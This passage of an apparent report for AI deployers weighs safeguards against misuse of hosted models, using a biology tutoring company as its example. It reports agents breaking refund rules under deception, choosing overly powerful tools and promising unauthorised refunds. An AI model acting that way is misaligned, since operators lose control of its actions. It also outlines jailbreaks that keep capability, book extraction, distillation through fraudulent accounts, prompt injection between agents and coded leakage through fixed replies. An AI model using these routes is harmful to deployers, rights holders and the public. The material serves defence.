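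The main disadvantage for a deployer is expense, since the text-only system with two stages cost about eight times as much to run as the final one. A deployer also lacks Anthropic's resources, which included a large team to build the classifiers and hundreds of thousands of hostile queries from people paid to break them. A tutoring company that wrote a short constitution, trained a classifier on it and tried a few dozen attacks would have a system similar in design to Anthropic's, but almost no evidence of how well it worked.

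A deployer could buy a filter instead of building one, but the attack tests above give little help in choosing. Timm and colleagues sent their requests straight to the providers' APIs, and Artificial Analysis used the makers' own APIs. Neither measured how much protection a filter sold to deployers would add to those models. A deployer that buys a filter should ask the seller for its bypass rate in the relevant subject, and for the number and type of attacks used to measure that rate.

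A second filter can still help a good deal. Suppose 2.9% of attacks get past the provider's safeguards and the tutoring company's own filter misses one in ten of those. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, only 0.29% of attacks would get past both, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds would fall from 77% to about 14%. But the company's filter and many of the provider's all classify text, and Cunningham and colleagues found that text classifiers tend to agree, so an attack that gets past one is more likely to get past the next. Timm and colleagues recommend using text filters only as one layer among several.

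The company's narrow product does give it an advantage over the provider. Anthropic has to set its thresholds so that chemists, programmers and novelists can keep working, but a tutor for secondary schools can refuse graduate-level virology without upsetting many customers. Pupils also have less control over the model than FAR.AI's testers did, because some attacks in the collection alter parts of the input that only the deployer can write, such as the system prompt. Someone with a stolen API key could write those parts too.

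### What only the provider can monitor

Many current models write out long private reasoning before they answer. Timm and colleagues recommend that providers monitor this reasoning, because signs of unsafe help may appear there before they appear in the reply, or when the reply disguises them. A deployer usually gets only the reply, so it can't inspect the reasoning, just as it can't inspect activations.

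The provider can also watch for patterns across many requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring alongside blocking. In ChatGPT, a high volume of risky biology or cybersecurity requests can lead OpenAI to temporarily run extra checks on everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. The checks can follow the account between ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. A deployer such as a tutoring company would not know if one of its pupils had asked another product about pathogens.

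The provider may not know that either. Every pupil's requests arrive under the tutoring company's account, so the provider often can't tell one pupil from another. OpenAI's *safety best practices* therefore recommend that deployers attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled version of the user's name or email address that stays the same over time. The identifier is optional, and without it an attacker's 50 attempts are mixed in with thousands of ordinary questions.

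Leaving out user identifiers can also hurt innocent users. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity in a deployer's traffic, it may temporarily cut off access to the models concerned. Identifiers may let it cut off only the user responsible. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation, so one pupil's activity could make the tutor unavailable to every school that uses it.

For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's *safety checks* describe blocks on individual identifiers, which OpenAI currently has no way to reverse. They leave the deployer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. The tutoring company is well placed to do this if schools issue the accounts. It can also link a pupil's conversations, notice repeated blocked requests and ask a teacher to find out why they are happening. If it locked an account after three attempts, an attacker with an independent 2.9%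 chance of success on each attempt would succeed about 8% of the time, compared with 77% for an attacker allowed 50 attempts.

Such a lock works only if the company can recognise an attempt, and it would sometimes lock out pupils whose homework was about viruses. A teacher could quickly resolve most of those cases. If the tutor instead lets anyone sign up with an email address, a blocked user can open a new account within minutes, and the company and the provider might not realise that both accounts belong to the same person.

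## What remains available after a filter is bypassed

The attack tests measured how often people get past a model's safeguards. How much they gain depends on what the model can still do. If the safeguards only suppress a capability, the main limit on an attacker who gets past them is that the jailbreak can make the model's answers worse.

### The jailbreak tax

Some jailbreaks give the model extra work to do before it reaches the question, and others distract it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the resulting loss its name and defined it as

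jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy,

where normal accuracy is that of the same model without safeguards. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions where the jailbreak worked, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. A model that normally gets 80% right and gets 40% right when jailbroken has paid a tax of 50%.

Early measurements suggested that attacks that bypass a filter could also greatly reduce the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But they warned that attackers could probably develop new attacks that preserve more of the model's ability.

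*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models at Anthropic in May 2026. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and expert testers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, most of them about biology. They tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score for each jailbreak, because a real attacker would look for the wording that gets the best answers.

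| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal → jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| CloningScenarios (gene cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| Average share of accuracy lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |

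Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the cloning questions. On the other four benchmarks, it lost an average of about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on all five benchmarks than the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. More capable models seem to lose less because they can handle the extra work a complicated jailbreak creates.

On WMDP, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 stays far above the 25% expected of a model that had lost the material.

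The older results still hold for the models tested. According to Zhu and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to more than 90% on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, depending on the attack. Because the tax depends on both the jailbreak and the model, a large loss on last year's model does not reliably predict the loss on this year's.

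#### The attack that gets through

An average over 28 jailbreaks understates the danger, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers and an attacker would use one that does. The strongest was an automated attack that Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues published in February. On 25 harmful biology requests, it evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time across three protected models and reduced the models' benchmark accuracy by less than 5%. The next strongest attack evaded the classifiers 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%.

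The 92% figure means that the classifiers caught two of the 25 requests. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that a strong attack can leave the answers almost intact. Zhu and colleagues compared 135 versions of the attack and found no link between how well a version evaded the classifier and how much it reduced the accuracy of the answers.

#### Reasoning and longer tasks

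Jailbreaks impaired reasoning more than recall. Averaged over all the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP biology. Without a jailbreak, letting the models reason before answering raised their GPQA scores by about 25 percentage points and their WMDP scores by only one. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

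Jailbreaks reduced performance more in a preliminary test on longer tasks. A version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training worked through open-ended biology tasks, using tools and handing parts of the work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The reductions on these longer tasks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

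That 40% may not last, because the jailbreaks were designed for single questions and a determined attacker would adapt them to longer tasks. The strongest attack did badly here, apparently because it interfered with the task's instructions, a problem an attacker could probably fix. But some of the jailbreaks only partly disguised what the agent was doing, so a working monitor would have stopped many of the runs.

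Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They would count on a drop in performance only if someone had tested that model with that jailbreak on that task. They studied only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, so their percentages may not apply to other models or to harmful questions. But the advice seems sound for a deployer, who can't usually predict which jailbreak an attacker will use.

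The tutoring company can still limit what a successful attacker gets by buying a weaker model. On all five benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak scored lower than Opus 4.6 with one. The difference was nearly 23 points on GPQA Diamond but less than six on WMDP biology, so a weaker model limits difficult reasoning much more than recall of facts. It would also be a worse biology teacher, though perhaps still good enough for secondary school.

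### Getting stored text out

Models also memorise some of their training text word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could get whole books out of four hosted models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more.

They counted only passages of at least 100 words that followed the book in order and almost word for word. Their measure was

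share recovered = words in those passages ÷ words in the book.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Jailbreak needed to start? | Share recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, after 258 attempts | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
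| GPT-4.1 | Yes, after 5,179 attempts | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini did have safeguards, despite the "No". In early runs, a guardrail against reciting copyrighted text stopped its output, so the researchers changed their settings and wording to avoid this. Grok 3 refused to continue only once, partway through *1984*.

*Harry Potter* was an unusually easy target. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, most of which an earlier study had found were heavily memorised by another model. Most runs recovered 10% or less of the book, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers chose different settings for each model, so they warn against ranking the models by these figures. All four models tested are now old.

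GPT-4.1's 4.0% mainly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter and repeated requests it had refused, they recovered more. A request that failed once could succeed later. A company that had tested only with the first method might have concluded that the rest of the book wasn't in the weights.

The researchers also tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue even its opening. A jailbreak cannot recover the exact text of a novel the model has never seen.

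A deployer that wants to block a particular book needs a filter that catches passages even when they differ slightly from the original, as Ahmed and colleagues' measure did. The filter also has to check the whole conversation, since a model can reproduce a long passage over several short replies.

### Copying a skill into another model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the replies of another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Outsiders can do it too if they collect enough replies. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models that gained substantial abilities from the replies of commercial models.

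The student model runs wherever its owner chooses, so questions to it never pass through the tutoring company's filters or the provider's classifiers, and neither company can correct it later. If the tutoring company discovers a jailbreak, it can improve its filter the same day, but this doesn't change a student model that someone has already trained. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that the safeguards on Claude do not transfer to such copies.

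A good filter still affects what a student model learns, because the student can't imitate replies that its owner never receives. The Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, recently tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the model's safeguards made the results so much worse that Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff considered less well protected.

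But a student usually has some knowledge already. It may know a good deal of biology but lack the teacher's ability to reason about it. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can help a student reach dangerous biological or cybersecurity capabilities even when the teacher's replies contain little about either subject. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the finding is right, a teacher that never answers hazardous questions could still contribute to a student's ability to answer them.

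#### The scale in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its reply. By September the numbers were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
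|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These exchanges total about 190 million, but not all of them were examples for training a student model. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, saving at least some of the exchanges for training.

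Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on them, so it isn't a neutral source. The US government has backed the general accusation in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including all of those above except Xiaomi. But it gives only a rough total of billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's individual counts.

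### Rate limits and account checks

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. It works best against an attack that needs many requests from one account. At 100 requests a day, the 5,179 attempts to jailbreak GPT-4.1 would have taken 52 days. The same limit would not have stopped Grok 3 from producing most of *Harry Potter*, because that took 52 requests.

Distillation needs far more replies, but an attacker can spread the requests out:

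replies collected = accounts × daily limit × days.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. A limit of 100 a day per account would have cut that sharply unless Alibaba had found more accounts. The same limit would barely have affected Moonshot's relay of customer questions, which sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six per account per day, which a pupil revising for an exam could easily exceed.

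A rate limit is therefore only as strong as the checks that stop one person from getting many accounts. Those checks are hard to enforce on a service open to the public. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China. Its suppliers get past checks on phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents, and some recruit real people to complete verification in person. Most of this effort serves students, developers and other ordinary paying customers rather than distillation, but the sellers earn extra by selling records of customers' conversations to companies that train models. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of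 an outright ban, a prediction that fits what happened after Anthropic's bans.

Providers can do more by looking at many accounts together. *DistillGuard* points out that a single distillation request looks just like a legitimate one. Anthropic looks for patterns instead, such as hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of similar prompts that target the same narrow skill. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together, and it can require users to prove their identity. The tutoring company sees only its own traffic, so it would miss a campaign that took a few hundred replies from each of many products.

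The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise providers to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, to make the replies less useful for training. The evidence that this works is weak. *DistillGuard* tested defences that change a model's output and found them generally insufficient. Such defences are also unsuitable for a biology tutor, because a pupil wrongly suspected of distillation might get a worse lesson without knowing it.

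Whether a defence works depends partly on who is attacking. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) proposes describing an attacker by the number of queries they can make, the data they already have and the ways they can use the API. In its case study, the same defence could count as effective or ineffective depending on these assumptions. The paper warns that leaving the assumptions vague may give a company a false sense of security, including when it uses the defence to support a claim that it complies with regulations.

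The tutoring company can make its assumptions fairly concrete if schools issue the accounts. If each pupil can ask 100 questions a day, an attacker with ten accounts would need 150 days to collect 150,000 replies, about the size of the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February disclosure. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker would need only a day and a half, but a school would probably notice 1,000 fake pupils.

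None of this helps against a stolen API key, and Anthropic reports that distillers often use keys stolen from legitimate businesses. Where the provider allows it, the company can cap spending on the key and set an alert for unusual traffic.

The company also has to protect its saved conversations. SenseTime, a Chinese company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from third-party applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations. Someone who obtained the tutor's records in the same way could train another model on them without opening an account.

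## Withholding documents, tools and free-form output

An attacker who gets past a filter gains access to whatever the model can still do. But some of a product's abilities depend on documents and tools that the deployer adds to the model. The biology tutor can quote next month's mock exam only if the tutoring company has put the exam in its document store, and it can change a pupil's grade only if the company has connected it to the gradebook. If the company withholds the exam or the connection, no jailbreak can supply it, because neither is part of the model.

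Withholding access gives a deployer without the weights its best claim to have removed something, but only under certain conditions. Ordinary code outside the model must decide whether to release the document or allow the action, because users can talk a model out of a rule. Every route to the document or action must pass through that code, and the model must have no other way to achieve the same effect. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C similarly advises developers to concentrate on safeguards that don't depend on a language model and that limit what the system can do.

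### Documents the model never receives

To build a document store, the company's software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that reflects its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a pupil asks a question, the software converts the question into a vector too and searches for the nearest vectors in the store. An index links each vector to its neighbours, so the search can follow these links instead of comparing the question with every passage.

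Each passage can also carry a label, such as "Year 10" or "teachers only". In the safest design, the database filters by these labels during the search, so a pupil's search covers only passages the pupil may read. The pupil's identity has to come from the login, not from anything the pupil types.

Many systems search first and discard forbidden passages afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites one in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another, moving the access check into the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The studies tested different systems, so their results aren't directly comparable, but both favour checking early.

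The check also depends on correct labels. If a teacher labels the mock exam "Year 10", the software will give it to Year 10 students. Using AI to work out who may read what doesn't necessarily help. In one study in the survey, such a filter scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

A company might prefer to give the model everything and tell it who may see what. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models on database questions with access rules and found a persistent trade-off between preventing leaks and answering legitimate requests. A model can also reveal a secret without stating it. For *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers put secret numbers in the prompts of eight models and tried to infer them from the replies. Requests such as listing numbers of the same length as the secret revealed the most.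 Six models gave away a one-digit secret every time. With eight-digit secrets, the researchers got 41% of the digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Blocking quotations doesn't keep the facts in a document secret either. Liu and colleagues let models read protected documents and used software to delete any run of eight words that matched the source. The software reduced the share of tests in which models copied long passages from between 64% and 89% to zero. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. To protect a fact, the company has to keep the whole passage from the model.

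Withholding documents by permission does little harm to legitimate users if the labels are right, but withholding passages according to how close they are to the question can do much more. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, filtering by closeness reduced copying but lowered a measure of answer quality from 0.39 to 0.13.

#### What survives a deletion

Deleting a document from the index stops the tutor from retrieving it, but the data may remain on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from a widely used vector database. The API then returned nothing for them, but all 500 vectors were still in the database's files. In a separate test on 98 deleted biographies, a model trained to turn vectors back into text recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care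 notes, which were unlike its training text.

A pupil can't do this through the tutor, because it requires the raw files or a backup. The company could therefore truthfully say that its tutor no longer retrieves the document, but not that the document is erased. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key, which reduced recovery to zero. An ordinary database deletion can leave the key on disk too, so the company has to wipe it properly.

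A withheld document may still be available through other copies. The tutor may have quoted it in a saved conversation that the software later feeds back to the model, or in a stored reply that the software reuses for common questions. A web search tool might find the same document online. Permissions can also remain in place after they are no longer needed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns against checking permissions only when a system starts. A pupil who had left the school might then keep access until the next restart.

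The model may also have learned the document in training. According to the same guidance, a system given documents may still use the model's internal knowledge, often without making this clear. If the company deletes a textbook chapter on viruses, the tutor can still explain viruses, but it can't reproduce a mock exam that the company wrote last week, kept private and never gave to the model. The guarantee is therefore strongest for new, private documents and weakest for common knowledge.

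### Tools and credentials

A language model can issue a refund only by writing a request in a set format, which software then carries out. If a company leaves the refund function connected and tells the model not to use it, the company is relying on the model to obey.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with simulated airline agents. The agents' prompts contained the rules on cancellations and refunds, and their tools let them break those rules. An agent built on GPT-4o broke the rules in 42.5% of attempts when a simulated customer made a forbidden request without any planned strategy. The rate was 70.0% when the attacking software first studied the rules and planned a deception, such as claiming to have bought insurance. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply helped, but across the models tested, at least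 one of four attempts still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Current models probably follow rules better than these older ones, but a lower failure rate doesn't guarantee that an agent will never break them.

If the refund function doesn't exist, the same deception produces an error message. The company must also withhold the credentials, because an assistant that can run code might find a payment key in its files and contact the payment system directly. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends keeping reusable credentials out of everything the model and its code can read. In the system it describes, the assistant names the service to call, and separate software attaches the credential and makes the call. The paper tests its authors' own product, but the design doesn't depend on it.

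Removing the function doesn't stop the assistant from promising a refund. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that offered to cancel a ticket and issue a $100 certificate, though the customer was entitled to neither. The conversation ended before the agent acted, and it got full marks on the benchmark because the booking database was correct, even though a real customer might have relied on the promise.

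Other tools may also achieve the same result. An assistant without a refund function might be able to issue store credit, reduce an order's price to zero or email the finance department. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only find and move files, but can still put private files on a public drive. A company therefore has to consider everything a tool can do, not just its intended use.

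*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks this down further into separate questions. For a gradebook tool, the questions are whether the model can see the tool, whether the current step needs it, which pupil's record it may open, how much of the record goes back to the model, and whether a helper agent gets the same access. The model shouldn't make these choices. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests in 544 scenarios, where 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

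#### Rules for tools that have to stay

A shop whose model handles refunds can't remove the refund function, but it can enforce its refund rules in the function's code. Before issuing a refund, the code looks up the order, confirms that it belongs to the logged-in customer, and checks the date and amount. Even if a customer convinces the model that they bought insurance, the code still checks the sales record.

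An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that checking who may read a document doesn't prevent this, because a permitted document can contain planted instructions.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed for this problem. Suppose a pupil asks the tutor to summarise an article and email the summary to a teacher. One model sees only the pupil's request and writes a short program to fetch the article, get it summarised and email the summary to the teacher. A second model, which has no tools, reads the article and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against the company's rules. Instructions hidden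 in the article can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program.

This protection fails if any route bypasses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The third received it as part of its instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent separately. None succeeded once the researchers kept trusted instructions and untrusted data apart in the messages between agents.

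CaMeL can make an assistant much less useful. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open models, most of them small. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 out of 13,935, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, partly because the models often wrote programs that didn't run. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a smaller drop with GPT-4o-mini, from 48.3% to 35.4%, with about seven times as much text to process. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-max took an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL, 6.3 without it, and 10.3 with a simpler check in code.

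Stronger models seem to lose less performance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found only a modest loss for the best ones. Assistants that operate a computer screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each step by looking at the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) kept up to 57% of leading models' performance by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. A fake cookie notice could still steer the assistant to a malicious website, because the approved plan included clicking on cookie notices.

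Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, allows an action only if the recipient, amount or other critical detail appears in the user's request. Code performs this check, without security rules written by a model. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the models completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of a message, which planted text can still influence.

CapLite also treats the user's requests as trusted, so it wouldn't protect the tutor from a dishonest pupil. A pupil who asks the tutor to email the mock exam to a private address has supplied the detail that the code looks for. The company would also need to check what that pupil is allowed to do. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the tutor is answering a pupil, its tools should do only what the pupil could do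 without the tutor.

### Replies from a fixed list

A company can also withhold free-form output by making the model choose from fixed replies. Suppose a quiz version of the tutor has eight possible replies, all written by the company, such as "Correct", "Check your units" and "Reread the section on enzymes". The model returns a number from 1 to 8, and code displays the matching reply. If the model returns anything else, the code displays reply 8, so the pupil reads only sentences the company wrote, whatever the model could otherwise write.

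A pupil could still use the choice of reply as a code. Eight options can distinguish the results of three yes-or-no questions, so each reply carries at most 3 bits of information. In general,

information in k replies ≤ k × log₂(number of options).

The attack that Glukhov and colleagues described needed 65 yes-or-no answers to spell a 13-letter word. If each question had eight options, a reply could carry three bits, and 22 replies would be enough. At five bits per letter, a hidden procedure of 1,000 letters would take 1,667 of these replies, or 17 days at 100 questions a day. A clever attacker would need fewer because much of English is predictable. A limit on questions only slows this attack unless the limit covers the pupil's whole time with the product.

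*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proves a more general limit for systems that cap what each reply reveals about a forbidden answer. The total over many replies is at most the sum of the caps plus an amount that depends on how the replies are related. The extra amount is necessary because two replies that reveal nothing separately can reveal the answer together, as when one is a random number and the other is that number plus the answer. With a fixed list, the total still can't exceed 3 bits per reply, because no reply can carry more than 3 bits of information of any kind.

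The limit applies to everything the pupil can observe. A visible error message would be a ninth option, and a delay that varied with the answer could also reveal information. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) estimates that showing a model's reasoning or token scores reveals about half a bit more per query. In its tests on seven models, the extra information cut the typical number of queries needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. The quiz should therefore return only the chosen reply.

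A one-bit reply can still be dangerous, because "Yes" could confirm that someone has carried out a hazardous step correctly. The company has to choose replies that would be harmless as answers to any question. Even "Correct" might be unsafe if pupils can type their own questions, so it would be safer if the company wrote the questions too.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a less restrictive design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The model finds the relevant parts of the official leaflet, and the software displays only those parts. All the text the user sees comes from the leaflet, but a user might persuade the model to leave out a warning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the design somewhat inflexible but don't measure how much flexibility it loses.

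The tutor could choose from 10,000 textbook passages in the same way. Each choice would carry up to about 13 bits, so a coded message would need fewer replies, but an editor would have approved every passage. The tutor could no longer explain an idea in a new way or respond to a pupil's particular mistake, which is much of a tutor's job.

### What the tutoring company can design out

| Hazard | What the company withholds | What else must be true |
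|---|---|---|
| Revealing an unpublished mock exam | The paper, until after the exam | No copy exists in saved conversations, stored replies or search results |
| Showing a pupil someone else's marks | Other pupils' records | Code checks the login on every request |
| Changing a grade | The function that writes grades, and its credentials | No other tool can write to the gradebook |
| Emailing a pupil's work to a stranger | Every recipient except registered teachers | No other tool can send data out |
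| Explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous | Free-form replies | No other part of the product returns free text |

The company could prevent the first four and still sell a useful tutor. The school district asked about the last one, and preventing it with the same certainty would mean giving up written explanations. The model learned the biology in training, not from the document store or the tools.

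Withholding web search would still help a little. The tutor couldn't fetch a recent virology paper for a pupil who didn't know where to look, though a pupil who had the paper could paste it in. The company could also give younger pupils only the quiz and give older ones the full tutor. It could then make a firm promise about the younger pupils' accounts, as long as those accounts couldn't open the chat.

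Someone who steals the company's API key can bypass its prompts and filters, but the key doesn't by itself give access to withheld documents or tools. The thief couldn't read the mock exam or change a grade unless the company had stored its documents with the provider under the same key or kept the gradebook's credentials with the key. The thief could get free-form replies, however, because only the company's own software limits replies to the fixed list.

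## What laws and regulators ask of safeguards

Most of the laws discussed here don't require a deployer to remove a capability. The EU's newest ban on a type of AI system requires adequate safeguards, and consumer law requires truthful claims. Data protection and copyright law come closer to requiring removal, because they can apply to what a model stores as well as to what it outputs.

### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

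Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, added the ban. It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material, so it is unlikely to affect a biology tutor that writes only text. But if the tutoring company added a hosted image model that turns photographs into anatomy diagrams, a pupil could upload a picture of a classmate and ask the tutor to remove the clothes.

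The regulation forbids a company to put a system on the EU market in two situations. In the first, making the banned material is the system's intended purpose, as with "nudification" apps. The second could catch the anatomy tool. It arises when the banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system also lacks

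> "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent"

that outcome. The safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account, and the company must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

This is a test of safeguards, and a model that could make the images can pass it. The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles and help courts interpret them, state that the ban shouldn't prevent providers from developing the technical capability. They also list measures that a company could use:

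| Measure in the recitals | Can a company with only API access use it? |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | No, because it doesn't control the training data |
| Refusal training | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Yes |
| Prompt guardrails while the system runs | Yes |
| Content classification and filtering | Yes, on both requests and results |
| Usage restrictions | Yes |
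| Abuse detection | Yes, in its own traffic |
| Notice and action (a way to report material and have it dealt with) | Yes |

These are examples, and a company doesn't have to use them all. In *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers of image, video and audio models to review their safeguards against the list. Its paraphrase of the list includes training data filtering and input and output classifiers.

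According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material. "Demonstrably" suggests that a company needs test results as well as a filter. The recitals also cover foreseeable ways around the safeguards that don't require significant technical modification. Typing a jailbreak requires no such modification, so the tutoring company couldn't dismiss jailbreaks as somebody else's misconduct.

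The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate. Suppose the anatomy tool gets a million requests, one in 1,000 asks for a banned image, and the filter stops 99% of those. Ten images still get through. That might meet the recitals' wording, "sufficiently reducing" the likelihood of such images, but it is harder to argue that it meets the article's requirement of "reliably preventing" them.

The meaning of "state of the art" is also unclear for a company without the weights. If leading developers clean their training data and monitor their models' activations, a deployer's filters may look second-rate. Under the recitals, measures should be reasonable for the specific system, which helps the deployer, but a regulator could reply that the deployer should have bought a better-protected model. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines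 on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the official interpretation may still change.

Testing the safeguards creates its own legal problem, because a tester who gets past a filter may produce child sexual abuse material. The recitals say the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance, but this depends on national law providing a defence. A company would need legal advice in each country before it started testing.

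### Who counts as a provider

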